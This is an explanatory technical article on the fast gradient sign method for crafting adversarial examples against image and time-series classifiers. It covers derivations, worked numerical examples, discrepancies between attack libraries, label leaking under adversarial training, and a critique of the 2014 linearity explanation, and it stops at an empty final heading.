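# The Fast Gradient Sign Method, from Image Classifiers to Time Series

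## Classifiers, loss gradients and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to make a neural network misclassify an input by changing each value of that input by the same small amount, up or down. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied it to classifiers of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as an electrocardiogram or a household's electricity use over a day. The gradient of the network's loss determines whether each value goes up or down, and training also uses a gradient of the same loss.

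### From an input to a loss

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The numbers may be pixel brightnesses or sensor readings. In a neural network the list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the outputs of the layer before it, using adjustable numbers called weights, and most layers then apply a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores a₁, …, a_K into probabilities:

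p_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

The results are all positive and add up to 1. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12, so the classifier predicts the first.

The loss is a number that is high when the correct class gets a low probability. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for time series classification*, a review of the field, write it as a sum over all classes, but the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, so only one term survives:

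L = −log p_correct

With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is. The loss can rise without making the prediction wrong. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.88 to 0.55, the loss more than quadruples, to 0.60, but the prediction stays the same. With two classes, the prediction changes only once the loss passes 0.69.

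Training consists of making the average loss J over a set of labelled examples small. The gradient of J with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, the rate at which J changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its rate:

w ← w − α · ∂J/∂w

Here α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Backpropagation computes all the rates of change in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss towards the input.

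An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Computing it takes little extra work, because the backward pass only has to run one stage further, from the first layer to the input.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a toy classifier gives class A the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and class B a score of 0. The input (1, 0.5, 1), which belongs to class A, has a class A score of 2, so the probabilities are again 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B.

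| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Change in loss per unit of weight | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Change in loss per unit of input | −0.24 | +0.12 | −0.06 |

A training step would raise all three weights, since each increase lowers the loss. An attacker trying to increase the loss would lower the first input value, raise the second and lower the third. These rates are exact only for vanishingly small changes. In a deep network they can change as the input changes, so the gradient at the original input only approximates the effect of a larger step.

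### Small changes that fool a network

A perturbation is what an attacker adds to an input to make the classifier err. If the attack succeeds, the result is an adversarial example, an input close to the original that the classifier puts in the wrong class. For time series, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2019) require that the predicted class of the perturbed series X′ differ from that of the original X, and that the distance between X and X′ be at most ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy instead describe misclassified inputs that differ only slightly from correctly classified ones. The two definitions can disagree when the network already misclassifies the original series. Under the 2019 definition, an attack that changes the predicted class then counts as a success even if the new class is correct, so the number of changed predictions can differ from the number of new errors.

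Neither definition requires a check that the perturbed input still belongs to its original class. Both use a small distance from the original input as a proxy for this, so the choice of distance measure matters a lot.

The max norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single value. For (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) it is 0.1. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which for the same perturbation is √0.03, or about 0.17. The perturbation (0.17, 0, 0) has almost the same Euclidean norm, but its max norm is 0.17. A limit on the max norm lets an attacker change every value as long as none changes by much, whereas under a Euclidean limit a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. Changing every value by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 whatever the input's length, but the Euclidean norm grows from 0.5 for 25 values to 5 for 2,500. FGSM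 uses the max norm, and its budget, written ε, is the largest max norm that a perturbation may have.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could make an otherwise accurate deep network misclassify it. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues list the findings that mattered most for their own work. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye. The same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures, or networks trained on other parts of the data. Softmax regression, a single-layer classifier, was also vulnerable, so depth cannot be the whole cause.

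Finding these images took a costly search. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l and looked for the nearest image that the network would assign to it. That problem is hard to solve directly, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out the substitute they used, which is to find the image x′, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that minimises

c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss_l(x′)

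The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the original image x, and the second is the loss computed as though l were the correct label. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, x′ stays close to x and keeps its class, and if c is too small, x′ changes more than it needs to. The procedure therefore tries several values of c. For each value it runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves x′ over many rounds, computing new gradients in each.

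The adversarial images were very close to the originals. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports a lowest average distortion of 0.062. But the search had to start afresh for every image, which, according to the survey, made it almost impossible to train a network on adversarial examples when the dataset was large. Szegedy and colleagues had fixed the outcome and minimised the size of the change, whereas FGSM fixes the size and raises the loss as far as it can, using one gradient and no search.

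### Time series and the UCR archive

A time series is an ordered list of real numbers x₁, …, x_T, usually one quantity measured at regular intervals. Classifying it means assigning the whole list to a class. Ismail Fawaz's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (2020), gives the example of a model that learns from electrocardiograms of healthy patients and patients with heart disease to detect whether a new electrocardiogram contains a pathology.

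Researchers in this field test their classifiers mostly on one public collection, the UCR archive, which began as a small project in a laboratory at the University of California, Riverside. It grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018). Each dataset has a fixed division into training and test series, so that anyone can repeat a result exactly. The experiments of 2019 used the 85-dataset version. According to the 2018 review, its series have 24 to 2,709 values, its datasets have 2 to 60 classes, and its training sets hold 16 to 8,926 series. Some of the test sets are also tiny. The Beef dataset has 30 test series, so a single changed prediction moves the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

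*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced all 128 datasets in the archive back to their sources. In 49 of them, the values are ordered but not by time, as in the outline of a leaf or the spectrum of a food sample. In 52, predicting the labels answers no real-world question, and in 41, the test series are not independent of the training series. The title refers to airway-pressure recordings from an experiment on detecting haemorrhage in pigs. The archive's task is instead to identify which of 52 pigs produced a recording.

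The heartbeat datasets can also be misleading. ECGFiveDays contains one person's heartbeats, and its two classes are the dates on which they were recorded. In CinCECGTorso, the task is to identify which of four people a trace came from. A successful attack on ECGFiveDays therefore makes a network mistake one date for the other, which is not a missed diagnosis. Swelam and colleagues still consider the archive reasonable for comparing algorithms, which is roughly how it is used in most of the evidence about FGSM on time series.

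The 85 older datasets are already z-normalised. Z-normalisation subtracts a series' mean from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives every series mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Dau and colleagues explain the reason with GunPoint, a dataset that records the height of an actor's hand on video as the actor either draws a gun or only points. If the camera zoomed in for a second session, or an actor wore higher heels, the raw heights would change although the gesture had not, and z-normalisation removes such differences. It also removes the original units, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above that series' own mean, whether the sensor recorded volts or kilowatts. For the datasets added in 2018, the archive provides raw values where possible.

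### Networks that slide filters along time

For years the standard baseline on the archive was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the class of the most similar training series. Unlike a neural network, it produces no class probabilities, so it has no cross-entropy loss to differentiate. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) proposed two neural network designs that later work adopted widely.

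Both are based on one-dimensional convolution. A filter is a short list of weights that slides along the series. At each time step, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the products to produce a new series. The filter (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) gives a moving average over three steps, while (−1, 0, 1) gives a large output wherever the series rises. Training sets the weights. Because the same filter passes over every position, it can detect a pattern anywhere in the series.

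The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three layers of such filters: 128 filters of length 8, then 256 of length 5, then 128 of length 3. Each layer also rescales its outputs to speed up training and sets negative values to zero. The third layer outputs 128 filtered series, each as long as the input. The network averages each series over time and passes the 128 averages to a softmax layer.

The residual network (ResNet) is deeper, with nine convolutional layers in three blocks before the same averaging and softmax. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct route back through the network and makes a deep network easier to train. In the 2018 review, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that ResNet's accuracy on the 85 datasets was not significantly different from that of the best non-neural methods, which were large ensembles of classifiers. This result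 made ResNet an obvious target for adversarial attacks a year later.

Backpropagation runs through either network to the input. For a series of T values, the input gradient is a list of T numbers, which one could plot as a curve under the series. In FCN, an attacker's change to one time step can reach at most 14 neighbouring positions in the third layer, and in a series of several hundred values the averaging step then dilutes it. Small changes at every time step reach every position, and averaging does not cancel them if they all push in the same direction.

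### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the input gradients of the model it targets, so the attacker needs the model's architecture and weights, or some other way to run the backward pass. A developer testing a classifier before release has this access, but someone outside the company usually does not and may see only the predicted class. White-box results therefore describe how fragile a model is to an attacker who knows everything about it, which is more than most real attackers would know.

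An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can use a surrogate model whose gradients are available, trained if possible on similar data for the same classes. The attacker makes adversarial examples on the surrogate and submits them to the target. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues call this a black-box attack. It depends on cross-model transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had often seen this happen with images, but the definition of an adversarial example does not guarantee it.

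## How the gradient sign step is computed

An attacker with white-box access can compute the input gradient, and FGSM turns it into a perturbation η that uses the whole budget ε:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

θ denotes the model's weights, x the input, y its label, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the input gradient. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The attacker then submits x′ = x + η to the classifier.

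### Deriving the formula

Ideally, the attacker would find the perturbation that raises the loss most among all those with a max norm of at most ε. For a deep network, no formula gives that perturbation. FGSM solves an easier problem, in which a linear approximation replaces the loss. With g for the input gradient at x,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The first term on the right does not depend on η, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible.

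The max norm makes this easy, because a limit on the largest change amounts to a separate limit on each change: every ηᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. Changing one value uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can maximise each term gᵢηᵢ on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. The whole perturbation is therefore ε · sign(g), and the approximate rise in the loss is

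ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

or ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which mathematicians write ‖g‖₁.

In *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, a lecture for a machine-learning course, Chan (2020) derives the same result from Hölder's inequality, by which the sum of the gᵢηᵢ is at most ‖g‖₁ times the max norm of η. Since the sign step attains this bound, no other perturbation within the budget increases the linearised loss more. Another perturbation may still increase the real loss more if the gradient changes much between x and x′.

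Goodfellow and colleagues describe the step as linearising the loss "around the current value of θ". This wording can be confusing, because the weights θ stay fixed throughout the attack and the derivation only works if the loss is expanded around the input x.

The permitted inputs form a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε, and FGSM moves x to one of its corners (unless some gradient entry is exactly 0). The corner depends only on the signs of the gradient entries, so an entry of 0.000001 moves its input value exactly as far as an entry of 10 does. FGSM always uses the full ε, even when a quarter of it would have changed the predicted class.

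### The steps and what they cost

As a procedure, the attack looks like this:

1. Run the network forward on x and compute the loss for the label y.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the input to get g.
3. Replace each entry of g with its sign.
4. Multiply by ε.
5. Add the result to x.
6. Clip any value that falls outside the valid range to the nearest limit.

Only the first two steps involve the network, so the method needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Checking whether the predicted class has changed takes another forward pass. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call any method that computes a single gradient "one-step". The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat the step and compute a new gradient each time.

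An attacker can process many inputs in one batch. Software often averages the loss over the batch, which divides every gradient entry by the number of inputs. Dividing an entry by a positive number does not change its sign, so the FGSM perturbation for an input does not depend on the batch size, provided the network treats each input independently.

The 2014 formula does not include the clipping in step 6, but most implementations for images offer it. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 that should go up can only reach 1, so it moves by 0.05 and contributes half of its expected gain. The clipped perturbation still increases the linearised loss as much as the budget and valid range allow, because both limit each value separately.

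The budget ε is in the units of the input, which vary between papers. Goodfellow and colleagues scale the pixels of handwritten digits to between 0 and 1, whereas Kurakin and colleagues give ε on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### A worked example

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier to try the method on. It computes a score s = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight, and predicts class +1 if s is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and the loss for a label y of +1 or −1 is log(1 + exp(−y·s)).

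Take the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) with b = 0, and the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6), which belongs to class +1. The score is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

so the classifier is right, with a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.40. The input gradient for class +1 is −(1 − 0.67)·w, or roughly −0.33 times the weights. With a budget of 0.2, the attack runs as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
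|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Input gradient | −0.66 | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Perturbation | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Perturbed value | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in score | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The changes in the last row add up to a drop of 0.8, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 4. The score falls from 0.7 to −0.1, which lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.48 and flips the predicted class.

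The loss rises by 0.34 to 0.74. The linear approximation gives a rise of only 0.27, because the loss gets steeper as the score falls. The sign step still produces the highest loss possible within the box, because it gives the lowest score there, and for an input of class +1 a lower score always means a higher loss. Goodfellow and colleagues call the method exact for logistic regression in this sense. With three or more classes, this result is no longer guaranteed even for a linear model, because the gradient weights the rival classes by their current probabilities, which change as the input moves.

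A smaller budget would have been enough in this example. According to Chan, the smallest max-norm change that brings a two-class linear classifier to its decision boundary is the absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 0.7/4 = 0.175, and any larger budget flips the class.

### Why the sign, and not the gradient itself

The most obvious alternative is to move along the gradient without taking signs. To stay within the same budget, the attacker scales the gradient so that its largest entry has size 0.2, which gives the perturbation (−0.2, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05). Only the first value moves by the full 0.2, and the other three move at most half as far. The score drops by 0.55, to 0.15, and the classifier still gets the input right.

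Changing each value by +0.2 or −0.2 at random is a useful control because the perturbation is the same size as FGSM's. The average change in the score is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Of the 16 possible sign patterns for four values, seven raise the score, seven lower it and two leave it unchanged. Only the pattern FGSM produces lowers the score enough to flip the class. Goodfellow and colleagues note more generally that noise with a mean of zero has an expected effect of zero on any linear score, and that in many cases it lowers the loss.

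The comparison with the raw gradient comes out differently if the limit is on the Euclidean norm. The input values then compete for one allowance, so it pays to spend most where the gradient is steepest. Chan derives the best step from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

η = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean norm. This step keeps the proportions of the gradient, and its approximate gain in loss is ε‖g‖₂. The sign step in the example has a Euclidean norm of 0.4. A raw-gradient step of that length lowers the score by 0.94, more than the sign step's 0.8, though it moves the first value by 0.34 and so breaks the max-norm budget of 0.2.

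| Perturbation | Max norm | Euclidean norm | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Raw gradient, same max norm | 0.2 | 0.23 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| Raw gradient, same Euclidean norm | 0.34 | 0.4 | −0.94 | −0.24 |
| Random signs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 on average | 0.70 on average |

So the sign step is the best linear attack only if a perturbation's size is measured by its largest single change. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, describes the max norm as the most common choice in adversarial attacks and notes that limiting the sum of the absolute changes instead leads to sparse attacks. In the example, the sign step's absolute changes add up to 0.8. Concentrating the full 0.8 on the first value, which has the largest weight, would lower the score by 1.6, if the input may go below zero. The algebra does not determine which of these perturbations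 a person would be least likely to notice.

The same ε also gives steps of different lengths under different norms. A sign step on n values has a Euclidean norm of ε√n, while a Euclidean step has a norm of ε. With ε = 0.2 in both formulas, the Euclidean step in the example lowers the score by only 0.47. For a time series of 500 values, the sign step is about 22 times as long as the Euclidean step, so comparing the two attacks at equal ε would unfairly make the Euclidean attack look weak.

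### Formulas and software that differ from FGSM

Kurakin and colleagues call the Euclidean step "Fast grad. L₂". They use "Fast grad. L∞" for the raw gradient divided by its largest absolute entry, as in the second row of the table. Like FGSM, this step limits the max norm (also called L∞) of the perturbation, but it is a weaker attack on the linearised loss. Akhtar and Mian (2018) describe all three in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* and credit the Euclidean version to Miyato and colleagues.

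CleverHans, a software library of attacks, came with a report that contains a more serious trap. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print the fast gradient sign method as

x* ← x + ε · ∇ₓJ(f, θ, x)

with no sign function. This is a different attack, and its size depends on how confident the classifier is. In the worked example it would bring the score down only to about 0.34. Suppose now that all four weights were ten times as large. The score would be 7, the classifier would be almost certain, and the gradient of the loss would be close to zero. The printed formula would then move no input value by more than 0.004 and lower the score by 0.1, while the true sign step would lower it by 8 and flip the class. A researcher who implemented the printed version could easily conclude that a confident classifier was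 a robust one.

In the CleverHans library's code documentation, "Fast Gradient Sign Method" refers only to the max-norm attack, and "Fast Gradient Method" refers to the extension of that attack to other norms.

Foolbox, another attack library, uses the name FGSM for a search. Its documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* says the attack adds the sign of the gradient with gradually increasing magnitude until the model misclassifies the input. In the example, it would stop just above 0.175. This search finds the smallest budget that causes a misclassification for each input, whereas FGSM at a fixed ε measures how many inputs the model misclassifies at that budget, so their success rates are not comparable. Such differences are a reason to follow the advice of Papernot and colleagues to report the software version and every attack setting.

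The original paper has slips too. Goodfellow and colleagues derive the loss of logistic regression under attack, which should be

log(1 + exp(−y·s + ε‖w‖₁))

for both classes, since the attack always moves the score the wrong way by ε‖w‖₁. They print y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b) inside the exponential instead. The two agree for y = +1, but for y = −1 the printed version subtracts the attack term, so the attack appears to help the classifier.

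### Aiming at a chosen class

FGSM moves the input away from its label and leaves the new class to chance. A targeted attack picks the new class in advance. The attacker computes the loss as though the target were the correct label, and steps down that loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

With cross-entropy, lowering this loss raises the probability of the target class. When there are two classes, the targeted step is the same as FGSM, because lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other.

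With three classes, FGSM and the targeted step can move the input in different directions. Suppose an input has two values and belongs to class A, and the classifier gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A's score is constant. Raising either input value by 1 raises B's score by 1. Raising the first value by 1 lowers C's score by 1, while raising the second by 1 raises it by 1. The input gradient for label A is (0.2, 0.4), so FGSM raises both values, which pushes the input towards B. The gradient for target C is (1.2, −0.6), so the targeted step lowers the first value and raises the second. FGSM needs a budget of about 0.35 to change the class, and the targeted step needs about 0.90 because C starts with a much lower probability than B.

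For some purposes, Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless recommend targeting a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many closely related classes, and Akhtar and Mian remark, in discussing random targets, that an attack that turns one breed of dog into another is not very interesting. The least likely class tends to be quite different from the correct one. The attacker can also find it from the network's output, without knowing the correct label.

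The evidence conflicts on whether FGSM or its least-likely-class version does more damage. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet and reported an error rate of about 63–69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255. Their results for the least-likely-class step on an ordinarily trained network work out to 69–73% for budgets from 2 to 16, which is slightly more damaging. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) reports the opposite order, with FGSM doing more damage than the least-likely-class and random-class versions, both on an ordinary network and on networks trained to resist attacks. Neither result settles which is stronger in general, and the three-class example suggests that the answer depends on how far behind the target class starts.

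### The true label or the predicted one

The y in the formula is usually the correct label, which a researcher with a test set knows. A real attacker may not know it, but can use the class the model predicts for the clean input instead. When that prediction is correct, the perturbation is the same.

Using the true label and using the predicted label give different results when the model is already wrong. Suppose the input in the worked example belonged to class −1, so that the score of 0.7 was a mistake. With the true label, FGSM raises the score to 1.5, and the classifier makes the same mistake with more confidence. With the predicted label, FGSM lowers the score to −0.1, which corrects the mistake.

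Using predicted labels instead of true labels changes the reported results. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 test series in a two-class problem. If an attack with true labels flips 50 of those 80 predictions and leaves the 20 errors unchanged, accuracy falls to 30%. If an attack with predicted labels flips the same 50 and also 10 of the errors, those 10 become correct and accuracy falls only to 40%. The fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, is 50% for the first attack and 60% for the second. The predicted-label attack therefore looks weaker by accuracy but stronger by fooling rate, although both attacks have the same effect on the series that the model originally classified correctly.

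### Label leaking

Using the true label causes a different problem when the network was trained on the same attack. Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed inputs with their correct labels to try to make it resist the attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 this way on ImageNet, once with FGSM and once with the least-likely-class step. Each time, they measured its accuracy on clean images and on images perturbed by the same attack.

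| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network was up to 12 percentage points more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

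Their explanation is that a single step based on the true label is a simple, predictable change that a network can learn to recognise. In logistic regression, for example, every input of class +1 gets the perturbation −ε · sign(w), and every input of class −1 gets the opposite. A more flexible model could learn to recognise these two patterns and infer the label from them alone. In a deep network the patterns vary from image to image, but enough regularity may remain for the network to learn. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they made the examples without the true label, and also when they used an iterative attack, whose output is presumably harder to predict.

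They also examined the network that Goodfellow and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more ordinary errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking in 2014.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, offer another explanation. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only least-likely-class examples, so the attack in training never used a true label. The network was 92.3% accurate on clean images and 95.2% accurate under true-label FGSM with a budget of 16. This suggests that a network can learn the pattern without seeing true-label perturbations.

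Na and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the loss surface more curved. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image and relies on it still pointing toward higher loss farther along. They compared the gradients at the clean and perturbed images, averaging over 128 images. In an adversarially trained 20-layer network, the correlation fell quickly and turned slightly negative for perturbation budgets between about 1 and 3. Once the correlation is negative, continuing in the original direction can lower the loss, so a long step may end at a lower loss than it started with.

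The measurement supports the idea that the loss bends, but it does not fully explain the gain in accuracy. The negative correlation was slight, and at a budget of 2 the 110-layer network's accuracy was 86.0%, still below its clean accuracy. A correlation also does not measure how steep the slopes are, so it cannot show whether the descent outweighs the earlier climb. The two explanations may describe the same thing, since a network that had learned to recognise the pattern would probably have a loss that bends along it.

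*Gray-box Adversarial Training* defines label leaking more loosely, as higher accuracy at larger budgets than at smaller ones. This is not enough to identify leaking, because a step that overshoots can produce the same pattern by itself. In the table above, accuracy under the least-likely-class attack also rises, from 72.8% to 73.4%, in the row that Kurakin and colleagues present as free of leaking. Under the same attack, the accuracy of their ordinarily trained network rose from 27.2% to 29.5% between budgets of 8 and 16, although it had seen no perturbed images in training.

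For testing robustness, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the predicted one. This prevents the perturbation from revealing the true label of an image the network misclassifies, which could lead the network to correct its mistake. The change helps less with images the network already classifies correctly, because the predicted label is the true label and the perturbation is identical. A network that has learned to recognise the perturbation's pattern would still classify those images correctly and look robust. An iterative attack is a better check. Na and colleagues found that BIM with a budget of only 4 cut the 110-layer network's accuracy to 9.2%.

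The predicted label also works poorly for adversarial training. In a shorter comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, a network trained on predicted-label examples was 40–43% accurate under FGSM, compared with 37–41% for one with no adversarial training. Training on least-likely-class examples gave 72–76%. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* keeps the true label despite label leaking, arguing that training needs the strongest attack available.

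None of this applies to a classifier trained only on clean inputs, because it could not have learned to recognize FGSM perturbations. For such a classifier, the choice of label matters only for inputs that it misclassifies before perturbation.

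## The 2014 image experiments and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM with an explanation of why it works. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because the networks behave too much like linear models, and they took the success of a single gradient step as evidence. But a single step could succeed for other reasons, so all of their measurements could be correct even if the explanation is wrong.

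### The attack results

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, changed its classification of a panda picture after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, that is the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, so the change was invisible. The 2014 paper gives no error rate for ImageNet, only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of much smaller images.

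| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% when wrong |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% when wrong |

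In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of examples before the FGSM attack and almost all of them after it.

These budgets are much larger than the one in the panda example. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from no ink to full ink, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by noting that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, so a classifier should tolerate such a change, and that people read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10, their preprocessing left the pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The MNIST error rates therefore describe mistakes a person would not make, but they don't show how often a change too small to see would fool the classifier.

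Goodfellow and colleagues used the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) to test a rival idea, that a generative model might be harder to fool because it learns what real digits look like, while an ordinary classifier only learns to tell the classes apart. The MP-DBM misclassified only 0.88% of clean digits but 97.5% of perturbed ones. They concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, though some other form of generative training might still help.

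Only the radial basis function (RBF) network reacted differently. Its output for a class peaks at one point in input space and falls off with distance from that point. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune, in the sense that their confidence is low when they misclassify perturbed inputs.

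That seems generous for a classifier that gets more than half its inputs wrong. The comparison of confidence is also unfair, because a softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so no softmax classifier on MNIST could have reached 1.2%. The RBF network is also too simple to classify well. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper versions, every model with enough of this behaviour to resist the attack had a high error on its own training data.

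### The argument for linearity

Before 2014, researchers suspected that non-linearity caused adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a real number picked at random is almost never rational. On this view, misclassified inputs lie in tiny pockets throughout input space, close to every image but almost never hit by chance, and only a highly non-linear function could have such pockets.

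The linear argument starts from a single unit with n inputs, which computes the score w·x. As in the logistic regression example, FGSM shifts this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If they average m, the shift is

ε · m · n

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a budget of 0.25 and an average absolute weight of 0.05, the score moves by 9.8. If all the weights have the same absolute size, random changes of ±0.25 move it by only about 0.35, because their effects mostly cancel. The ratio is √n for n pixels, or 28 here. This explains how random noise can barely affect a classifier while a perturbation of the same size that follows its weights affects it strongly. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

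They then extend the argument to deep networks. Researchers choose components such as ReLUs, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, because nearly linear functions are easier to train. They tune networks with sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, to stay in the steep and nearly straight middle. So a perturbation that works on a linear model should also work on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude from this, and from FGSM's success, that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples and is the main reason networks have them. They also use linearity to explain why one example can fool several models.

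"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets by moving one image of a 4 along its FGSM direction, with ε running from negative to positive values, and plotting a maxout network's ten class scores before the softmax. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong predictions held over wide ranges of ε. If the adversarial examples had lain in tiny pockets, a slightly longer step would have restored the right answer. The straight segments alone prove little, because a maxout network is made of linear pieces by construction. The relevant evidence is how far each piece extends, which the plot shows for only one image along one line.

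The linear explanation also predicts that nearly linear networks should be confident about inputs far from any real image, because a linear score keeps growing with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them and softmax regression on 59.8%, while the RBF network made no errors. These results fit the prediction, but replacing the maxout network's softmax with ten independent outputs cut its error rate to 68%, so the output layer again accounts for part of the effect.

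### Whether more inputs make a classifier weaker

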